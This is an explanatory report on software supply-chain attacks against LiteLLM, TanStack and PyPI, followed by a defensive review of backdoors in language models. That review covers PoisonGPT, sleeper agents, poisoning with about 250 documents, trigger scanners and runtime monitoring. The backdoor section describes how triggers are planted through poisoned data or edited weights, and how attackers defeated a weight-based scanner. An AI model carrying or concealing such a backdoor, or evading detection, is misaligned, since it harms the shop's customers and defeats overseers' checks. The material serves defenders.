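PyPI also accepts attestations, which connect a file's hash to the workflow that published it. It accepts them only with uploads that use trusted publishing, and it checks that the signer matches the publisher in the maintainer's settings. A user who requires an attestation can therefore reject a file uploaded with a stolen token. This requirement would have blocked LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, it seems, the malicious Guardrails AI release. It is practical only for projects that normally publish attestations, because it would also block genuine releases from projects that don't.

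### How attackers published through TanStack's pipeline

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of them, react-router, has about 12.7 million downloads a week (Borecraft, 2026). CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, an analysis by a security company, notes that TanStack had adopted trusted publishing to get rid of stored npm tokens. Every maintainer also used two-factor authentication.

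The attackers got around both measures without taking over a maintainer's account. TanStack published a detailed report afterwards, and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the method as a combination of an unsafe workflow, a poisoned cache and a token taken from a running build. The steps were roughly these:

1. The attackers copied TanStack's repository to their own account and proposed a change to the original. CybelAngel reports that they gave the copy an unrelated name, "configuration", to make it less obvious.
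2. One of TanStack's workflows responded to the proposal. It used a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`, which runs a workflow with the privileges of the project receiving the change. This is dangerous if the workflow also runs the outsider's code.
3. The attackers' code put malicious files in the build cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.
4. The release workflow later fetched those files from the cache, so the attackers' code ran inside the release build.
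5. That code found the workflow's identity token in the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The security company Rapid7 lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026. The malware stole credentials, and the attackers published it without changing the release workflow.

Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack* attributes the attack to TeamPCP and reports that an outside researcher noticed it within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour, which warns npm users but does not stop them from installing the package. npm removed the files only later that evening.

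### Which malicious packages had attestations

The campaign soon spread beyond TanStack. By the next day, Borecraft put the total at 373 malicious versions across at least 169 packages, though trackers counted them differently. LiteLLM reports more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. The PyPI packages were Guardrails AI and version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's library. Mistral AI's npm package was also affected.

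The evidence about attestations differs from package to package:

- **TanStack.** CybelAngel reports that the malicious packages had valid provenance and calls this the first documented case on npm. Borecraft describes the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3.
- **Mistral AI on npm.** Borecraft lists the package as part of the campaign, but its explanation of the valid attestations concerns TanStack's pipeline. It would be a mistake to assume that every package the campaign reached had them.
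- **Mistral AI on PyPI.** The library's public repository had no release numbered 2.4.6. This suggests that somebody uploaded the file directly, in which case it had no PyPI attestation, but it is not proof.
- **Guardrails AI.** If the attackers uploaded it with the stolen publishing passwords, PyPI would not have accepted an attestation with it.

The claim that malicious releases passed provenance checks is therefore well supported for TanStack, unproven for Mistral AI's packages, and probably false for Guardrails AI.

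### Why the TanStack packages passed

A user who checked one of the malicious TanStack packages on 11 May would have got these results:

1. The package's hash matched the hash in the attestation, because the malware was already in the package when the pipeline signed it.
2. The signature was valid, because GitHub had issued the identity token to a real TanStack build. Code that can obtain such tokens can also request a Sigstore certificate.
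3. The source repository was TanStack/router, which is the correct one.
4. The workflow was the one that TanStack normally uses for releases.

Every result was correct, but together they showed only that TanStack's pipeline built the file, which was true throughout the attack. The file could still contain other people's code, because the build also used a cache that outsiders had filled.

The attack casts more doubt on how people assign the Level 3 label than on signatures or isolated builds. SLSA requires a Level 3 build service to prevent one build from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses, but the attackers did exactly that. The service must also keep the secrets that authenticate provenance out of reach of the build steps. An attestation names the builder, and whoever checks it must decide what level that builder deserves. The files may have carried attestations that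 people usually treat as Level 3, but the build that produced the files lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes a forensic review with two security companies, Mandiant and Veria Labs. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the main changes were the isolated environments and trusted publishing it had planned after the attack, a separate repository for releases, signed container images, and Docker release tags that nobody could move later. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office could publish a release.

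On 21 October 2026, this pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

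The agent system needed access to GitHub to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of the organisation's owner, with all the owner's permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the system and took this token. GitHub did not require a second factor, because it issues such tokens after the user has already provided one. The attacker then ran workflows that collected other secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.

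The attacker next tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. A rule required approval for the change, and nobody gave it, so the change was blocked. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rule and made the change. The pipeline now took its source from Berri-AI/litellm, which the attacker controlled, instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

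A release still needed someone to start it and someone to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule so that it could issue fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the laptop rule as well, and suspect that the attacker used separate accounts to look less suspicious in the logs.

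Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM initially believed the tokens came from the logs of an internal gateway, where responses from Claude Code had sometimes included them. Jensen and Wang's later account replaces this with a different origin.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. As in March, this isn't a count of victims. The malware ran whenever Python started and stole cloud passwords and the login files of AI coding tools. It also tried to read the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. About four and a half hours later, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could reach.

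### Whether the October signatures were valid

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It had told users to check each container image release against a single public key, and recommended fetching that key from one fixed commit so that an attacker could not substitute another. This was good advice, but if the pipeline signed the malicious image with the usual key in October, as the company's statement implies, the image would have passed the check.

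The case of the PyPI package is less clear. The pipeline used trusted publishing, so the package could have had an attestation. Any attestation would have been valid, because the release ran in LiteLLM's real release repository with permission to publish.

Some of the other changes LiteLLM made after March worked. The company says all previous versions are safe, and tags that nobody can move would have prevented the attacker from replacing an older image. This protected users who asked for a particular older version, but those who asked for `latest` or `main-stable`, which are meant to move, received the malicious image until 14:20 UTC.

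LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack, and in November it switched to Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Each new signature identifies the workflow that made it. Neither change would stop an attacker who controls the workflow, as the attacker did in this case.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

CybelAngel writes of TanStack's provenance, "It just happened to be signing the attack." This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an attestation as proof that software is safe. A company that allowed only npm packages with valid provenance would have accepted the malicious versions. If it had stopped scanning packages that passed this check, it might have been worse off than a company with no such rule.

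Supporters of signing make a narrower claim. When LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance to its pipeline, it said the purpose was to let users confirm where a release came from and to prevent silent changes after publication. The two attacks on genuine pipelines do not contradict this claim, because in both cases the malware was there before the signing. If an intruder at a registry or on a download server replaced a signed file, users who check signatures would still detect the change. Attacks of this kind do happen, as in March, when attackers moved Trivy's tags to unsigned revisions.

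Provenance can also shorten an investigation. TanStack's attestations linked 84 malicious files to one repository and its release workflow, which gave investigators reason to look there before searching the maintainers' laptops for stolen passwords. In the LiteLLM case, according to Help Net Security, the attacker used an engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which limited the logs available to investigators. But the container image's build records still named Berri-AI/litellm as the source, and the attacker could not delete the copies held by people who had already downloaded the image.

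Sigstore's transparency log also provides a public record, but it is mostly useful after the fact. An outside researcher noticed the TanStack packages within half an hour. To spot them in the log, a maintainer would have had to recognise that entries in TanStack's own name were unexpected.

Provenance did not protect TanStack's users, as critics point out, but its defenders are right that it still rules out substitution after the build. The shop can usefully change its policy, which so far has only required the signature to come from the expected signer.

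### What a stricter policy would have caught

The table applies five possible rules to the three attacks. The shop itself can enforce the rules on source and signer, and can rebuild a package if its source code is public. The package's maintainers have to arrange isolated builds and approvals.

| Rule | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from the expected workflow | Caught, if LiteLLM had normally published attestations | Missed | Probably missed |
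| Source matches the commit of the official release | Caught | Probably missed | Caught |
| Second person approves the release | Caught | Perhaps delayed | Missed |
| Isolated builds | Prevented | Prevented | Missed |
| Independent rebuild gives the same file | Caught | Caught | Caught, if rebuilt from the official source |

For each important package, the shop would store the official release's repository name, workflow and commit. Its pipeline would compare these with the attestation or build record before installation. In October this comparison would have detected a mismatch of a single hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. The shop would need to record the source as well as the workflow, because the attacker ran LiteLLM's real release workflow on false source code. The comparison would probably not have caught the TanStack packages, whose provenance named the genuine repository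 and workflow.

The March attackers needed only a token to upload LiteLLM, so requiring a second person's approval at the registry would have stopped them. In May, the same requirement would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to ask why a release was running. But if they had been expecting a routine release, nothing in the request would have shown that the cache was poisoned. LiteLLM had a two-person rule in October, but it failed because the attacker controlled two people's accounts. Approval from a separate device gives more protection, provided the organisation's owner cannot turn off the requirement with the same token used for everything else.

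TanStack's release workflow would have been safe from this attack if it had started with an empty cache, or with one that outsiders' proposals could not write to. Maintainers can also build the package in one job and publish it from another that runs no project code. This would keep the publishing token away from malicious build steps, but without a clean cache, the first job could still pass a malicious package to the second. Neither measure would have made a difference to LiteLLM in October, when the pipeline correctly built the source code it received.

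**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Someone outside the project can rebuild a release and compare the hashes. A rebuild of TanStack's source without the poisoned cache would have produced a different file from the one on npm. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM's official 1.107.0 source on GitHub did not contain the malware, so a rebuild from there would also have exposed the October release. But a rebuild from the repository named in the image's build records would have reproduced the malware, and the matching hashes would have appeared to confirm the release.

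This is the strongest of the five rules and the hardest to apply. Many builds record the current time or store files in an unpredictable order, and either can change the hash of a harmless package. Compiled code also depends on the exact compiler version. The malicious LiteLLM release came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, and checking a whole release like that would mean reproducing all seven. The shop could reproduce only the build it installs, and only for packages that hold valuable keys, such as the gateway. For other packages, it could compare the published files with the source and look into any it cannot explain. The start-up files in 1.107.0 would have stood out in such a comparison.

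All five rules can fail if the malware is in the official source code. The attacker in October had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories and could have put it there, though the public might have noticed sooner. The repository, commit and workflow would then have been correct, and an independent rebuild would have matched. Only a package scanner or a person examining the code or its behaviour could have found anything wrong before installation.

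## Whether any check can find behaviour trained into a model

Suppose the shop's contractor delivers a LoRA adapter that answers ordinary questions well but promises a full refund to anyone who types "velvet harbour". The weights are in safetensors, the folder contains no code, the chat template matches the original publisher's, and the contractor's signature is valid. The shop would accept this adapter under every rule described so far.

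The adapter contains a backdoor triggered by the phrase "velvet harbour". No advisory covers the adapter, a model-file scanner finds only tables of the correct sizes, and the signature correctly shows that the contractor delivered them. None of these checks examines how the numbers in those tables combine when the model processes the trigger phrase.

Harmful behaviour trained into a model is the hardest problem for checks meant to establish a component's safety before deployment, and so the strongest argument for monitoring the application while it runs.

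### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker can add examples to the training data in which a customer types the phrase and the assistant promises a refund. The model learns to reproduce those examples along with the honest ones. If the contractor bought the data from someone else, they may not know about the backdoor and may sign the adapter in good faith.

An attacker with a copy of a finished model can also edit its weights directly, or train and share a malicious adapter, which leaves the base model's signature valid.

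*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers to appear together, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase. A backdoor that responds to a topic may affect ordinary customers who have never heard of the attacker.

### PoisonGPT and the sleeper agents

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, in 2023. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a table of weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 makes the same kind of change. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but still answered other questions correctly.

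The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is a weak test, because a false fact about the moon is unlikely to affect a model's score on toxic language. A history benchmark that left out the moon landing would have the same problem, and nobody can write a benchmark that covers every fact.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to coverage in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI but did not reveal that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin made the experiment public. A check for EleutherAI's signature would have exposed the imitation.

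Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) summarises Anthropic's 2024 test of whether developers could train a backdoor out of a model. Anthropic's researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds that adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to hide its trigger better. The researchers planted the sleeper agents' backdoors themselves, so the experiments provide evidence about how long a backdoor lasts, but little about how easily an outsider could plant one.

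### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that poisoning depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Under that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

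Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 13-billion-weight model read about 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680, so the poisoned share was

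250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the shop's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A contractor therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad examples.

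The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a subtler one, such as promising a refund only in certain circumstances, needs more examples. They also did not give their models realistic safety training afterwards. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. It is still uncertain whether a backdoor planted on the open web would survive in the finished assistant that reaches the shop. A backdoor in the contractor's adapter would not have to survive further training, because the shop installs the adapter as it is.

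### Searching for the trigger with test prompts

The shop could test the assistant with thousands of questions before putting it into service. For illustration, suppose that a trigger appears in one test prompt in a million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 random prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

The shop would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of getting the bad answer. It would also have to recognise that answer, which is easy for gibberish and harder for a plausible false statement.

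The one-in-a-million assumption is too optimistic if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, and random testing will not find the one that is the trigger. The assumption is too pessimistic if the backdoor responds to a common topic, because a few hundred varied questions might reveal it.

Backdoors also respond to more inputs than their makers intend. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. This makes backdoors easier to find by testing, though an attacker can offset this by requiring several triggers at once.

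*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a way to make testing less random by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Neither method found anything in one of the six models. Repeating a prompt worked almost 1% of the time, which suggests that the chance of hitting most of these triggers was far higher than one in a million, so the results probably overstate how well both methods work.

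Knowing which bad action to look for helps only a little. The shop is worried about unauthorised refunds, so it could search for inputs that cause them. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation, in which the auditor knows the bad action but not the trigger. Their methods recovered triggers that depended on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from simple demonstration models, but failed in more realistic settings.

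Testing can show that the assistant behaves well on the kinds of questions the shop asked. This is useful because most faults in an assistant aren't caused by an attacker and appear in ordinary use.

### Scanners that look for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner avoids guessing by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents tend to memorise these examples. The scanner works roughly as follows:

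1. It gives the model only the markers that open a turn in its chat template, and records what the model writes. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned examples.
2. It picks out strings that stand out in this text as possible triggers.
3. It measures how the model reacts to each string. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much less random, because the model is now heading for a fixed response.
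4. It returns a ranked list of candidates.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check the commercial model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's to get ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. For each token k in the vocabulary, it multiplies ΔW by the numbers x that represent the token at that point in the model, and measures the size of the result:

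σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the model reads that token. But fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others, even when the data are clean, so the method compares σ with its average μ and standard deviation s across clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

In an invented example, the token "order" has σ = 9 in the suspect model and an average σ of 9 in clean models, so its z is 0. The token "velvet" has σ = 5 in the suspect model, and its σ in clean models averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is therefore 10, and it ranks above "order" despite its smaller σ. In one of Khilar's tests, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

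Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026) calculate 20 statistics from an adapter's weights and train a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from harmless ones. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that returns a verdict of backdoored, suspicious or clean.

| Method | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Main condition |
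|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The model memorised its poisoned examples |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test | The defender has the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | All in the test set | None in the test set | The defender has hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base model |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5, but all 5 rated suspicious | The scanner finds a prompt that draws out the behaviour |

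The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and apply to backdoors that produce a fixed response. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies between answers, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger. Khilar notes that in an earlier competition, methods for recovering triggers found about 16% of them, roughly as many as random guessing.

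The tests are too small to establish a rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of raising no alarm on 13 clean models. The scanner in the last row of the table rated every clean model as suspicious, which would leave the shop no way to approve one. It would probably give the same rating to a model with a backdoor that it failed to confirm.

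Another weakness is that these methods, particularly those that read weights, may not work on larger models. Khilar's main results come from models with well under a billion weights. Khilar also cites a study of adapters in which detection was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation using simple weight statistics, but only on a single model of 1.5 billion weights. If the shop's assistant runs on a model with 70 billion weights, the shop has little evidence that any of these methods would work.

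Haselhorst and colleagues tested a different approach on larger models with around 7 billion weights. They trained a model they believed to be clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation learned the ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts never triggered it. They then gave both models 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed.

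One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above normal on the trigger prompts and 3.7 on similar prompts, which are all a defender would have. Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the ranking put relevant groups near the top, not how often a defender would correctly call a model backdoored. Some group will come first even for a clean model. If the trigger is a phrase such as "velvet harbour", a general collection of prompts may contain nothing similar.

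### Attackers who know the scanner

Khilar also tried to evade the method. Adding the detection formula to training as a penalty reduced the triggers recovered from two of two to none, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Planting the backdoor in later layers and filling the earlier ones with harmless-looking changes defeated the method in all 16 attempts. The paper is public, so a skilled attacker could do the same.

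Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own method and report that the attack could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tried only one natural form of the attack, and the attacker did not know the defender's prompts.

Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker can build backdoors into certain simple neural networks so that no efficient test of the weights can find them. For one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not help. The proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. They do not cover backdoors created by poisoned data, which may always leave some trace. Although the proofs don't settle the question for language models, they make it unwise to expect a scanner that can certify any model from any source.

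For now, a scanner is most useful when it finds something. If it returns "velvet harbour", the shop can test the phrase in a minute by typing it in, and the result will be hard to dispute. If it finds nothing, the adapter probably doesn't contain a simple backdoor of the kind the scanner was built to detect.

### Finding out which model another came from

A statistical test can show whether one model was made from another without access to either one's files. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that two models choose on the same random prompts. For T prompts, the similarity μ is the share on which they agree:

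μ = (number of matching tokens) ÷ T

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares μ with the results for a set of control models. The test identifies the suspected parent as the real one only if that model matches the tested model significantly better than every control does.

Suppose that a supplier offers the shop a model and claims to have built it from a well-known open one. On 3,000 prompts, the two agree 1,500 times (50%), while the closest of ten controls agrees 900 times (30%). The difference, divided by its standard error, is

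(0.50 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × 2 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 15.8

The strictest of ten such comparisons requires only about 2.6, so the claim is very probably true.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it identified 80% to 90% of the derived models. Using more prompts identified more derived models but also produced more mistakes, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

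A correct result shows whether one model was derived from another, but not whether it is safe. PoisonGPT was derived from GPT-J-6B, so it would almost certainly pass as a descendant. The test is more useful after someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model. The shop could then check whether a supplier's model was derived from that one, even if the supplier kept no records. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to hide the model's origin, and acknowledge that a supplier could disguise it by deliberately altering the outputs.

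### Signed records of training data

A signed training record connects a model's weights to the data and program that produced them, which a signature on the finished files does not do. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check such a claim by rebuilding the package. Huynh and Hardouin explain that this rarely works for models, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights, and repeating the training of a large model would often cost too much anyway.

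Mithril Security, the company that made PoisonGPT, planned to use secure hardware on the training machine to produce a verifiable record of the dataset and program used to train a model. The company was promoting its own product, but the reasoning is sound, because a model edited after training, as PoisonGPT was, would no longer match its record.

A complete and accurate record of the training data would still not show that the data were clean. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it would have listed 260 billion tokens without flagging the 250 poisoned documents. The record becomes useful later, if somebody identifies a poisoned source and needs to know which models were trained on it.

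Checks are more likely to work on adapters because their datasets are small. If the contractor used 2,000 example conversations, one of the shop's staff could read them all in about 17 hours, at half a minute each. A strange refund promise would stand out even if the trigger did not. A dishonest contractor could hand over a clean dataset and a poisoned adapter, so it would be safer for the shop to train the adapter itself from the data it had read. This takes little compute with LoRA, and would leave only the base model to worry about.

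### Watching the model in use

An attacker who wants a refund has to type the trigger phrase, "velvet harbour", into the shop's assistant. The shop could not have found that phrase with millions of test prompts, but a monitor can detect the wrong result without being given the phrase. For example, a rule that limits refunds to 50 euros applies whatever phrase the customer used, and the logs will then contain the trigger.

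Runtime monitoring is therefore more likely than any build-time check to catch an unknown backdoor, provided it examines what the model does. Filters that examine only prompts are poorly suited to this, because a trigger can be a pair of harmless words. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports that four input scanners, tested on models that handle text and images, detected almost none of the triggers made of ordinary words. One scanner, a gibberish detector, caught 70% of prompts in which the trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet.

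A monitor can also read the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers could build some of these classifiers without knowing the trigger. The models were laboratory examples with obvious bad behaviour, so the score would probably be lower against a careful attacker. Detection is easier if the shop already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features inside models of 1 and 8 billion weights separated prompts with a known trigger from others almost perfectly. Both techniques require access to the running model, which the shop has only for the model on its own servers.

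Output monitoring is weakest when a bad answer looks like a good one. If a backdoor made the assistant quote a 14-day return period instead of 30 days, the reply would contain no abuse, private data or tool call, so a monitor would have to compare it with the shop's written policy to catch the error. A false fact like PoisonGPT's could go unnoticed until a user who knew better complained. The monitor also has to block bad answers, not just record them, or the first use of the backdoor will succeed.

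None of this applies to malicious code. Weights can do harm only through what the model writes or the tools it calls, and the shop can monitor both. Malicious packages like LiteLLM 1.82.8 bypass both monitors. If the shop lets its assistant run commands, a backdoor in the weights could also lead to malicious code, by making the assistant download and start a program. A monitor could stop the command, but not the program once it was running.

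## Whether to install updates at once or wait

Many new releases fix known flaws of the kind that software composition analysis (SCA) detects, which is a reason to install them quickly. But a new release may itself be malicious, and waiting gives somebody else a chance to find the malware first. In spring 2026, users of the LiteLLM gateway faced both a known flaw and a malicious release within a month.

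On 24 March, anyone who installed the newest version got malware that stole passwords. On 19 April, the maintainers released version 1.83.7 to fix a flaw, CVE-2026-42208. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the gateway had copied a caller's access key into a database command, so a stranger could alter the command by sending a fake key. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* reports that Sysdig, a security company, saw the first attack 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared. The attacker went directly to the database tables holding the most valuable secrets.

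### How a waiting period works

A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. Suppose examplepkg 2.4.0 came out three weeks ago and 2.4.1 two days ago. With a seven-day wait, the installer selects 2.4.0, and 2.4.1 becomes available in five days.

Most of the popular installers added this feature within about a year. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists five JavaScript package managers that added it in six months, followed by the main Python installers (uv, pip and Poetry). Nesbitt found no discussion of it for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager.

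A wait set in one project's settings doesn't apply to packages installed elsewhere on the computer. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a single `pip install litellm` outside the project would have bypassed the wait in March. PyPI therefore recommends setting the wait once for the whole machine.

Update tools such as GitHub's Dependabot can also wait before proposing upgrades to a project's maintainers. Since July 2026, Dependabot has held back ordinary updates for three days unless the project chooses another period, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Snyk's tool waits 21 days, and users cannot change this.

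Few projects chose to delay updates before waiting became the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories (9.2%) adopted a Dependabot wait, usually of seven days, between July 2025 and April 2026. Projects may have chosen seven days more because of automatic checkers than because they had calculated the risk. Warnings from these tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one tool, zizmor, flags any wait under seven days by default. One repository misspelled the setting's name, so its wait had no effect.

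The installer also needs a reliable release date. PyPI records when it received each file, and an attacker cannot easily change that record. Nesbitt reports that for GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in GitHub's build pipelines, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code revision. A release published yesterday from code dated 100 days ago would therefore pass a seven-day wait. Whoever creates a revision can also falsify its date, as the attackers did with trivy-action.

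### Mirrors and pins

A private mirror is a company's own store of the packages it uses. The shop's laptops and build pipeline would download from it instead of PyPI, and the mirror would admit new releases only after the wait. Cloudsmith, which sells such a service, suggests 7 to 14 days. The main advantage is that nobody has to configure each tool correctly. An editor plug-in that installs its own packages, like the one that infected McMahon's laptop, would also have to use the mirror if the firewall blocked PyPI.

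A mirror has to remove packages as well as add them. If PyPI withdraws a release on the eighth day, the shop's mirror may still offer the copy it added on the seventh. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a search of major PyPI mirrors that found more than 4,500 malicious packages.

Pinning and waiting work well together because the lockfile fixes which versions the shop installs, and the wait keeps new releases out of the lockfile until they have been public for a while. Without a wait, a developer who updated the lockfile on the morning of the LiteLLM attack could have recorded the malware's hash as the approved one, and every later hash check would have passed.

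### PyPI's 14-day rule

A release on PyPI can contain many files, such as separate wheels for different versions of Python. Until July 2026, a publisher could add a file to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version that people had trusted for years. A team that had pinned the version number but not the file hashes might have installed it.

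PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that its staff knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, and that the compromises of LiteLLM and telnyx had revived an older discussion about blocking such uploads. The rule would not have stopped either attack, because both used new version numbers.

The main objection came from projects that add support for new Python versions to releases they have already published. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new release instead.

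PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because it has not formally defined when a release is closed and offers no way to check. Even with the rule, a team that waits seven days could approve a release on day 7, and an attacker could add a file to it on day 10. A lockfile with hashes would block the new file.

### How long malicious releases last

| Malicious release | Time before withdrawal or discovery |
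|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| chalk and debug (npm), September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx (npm), August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud passwords | About 3 years 8 months |

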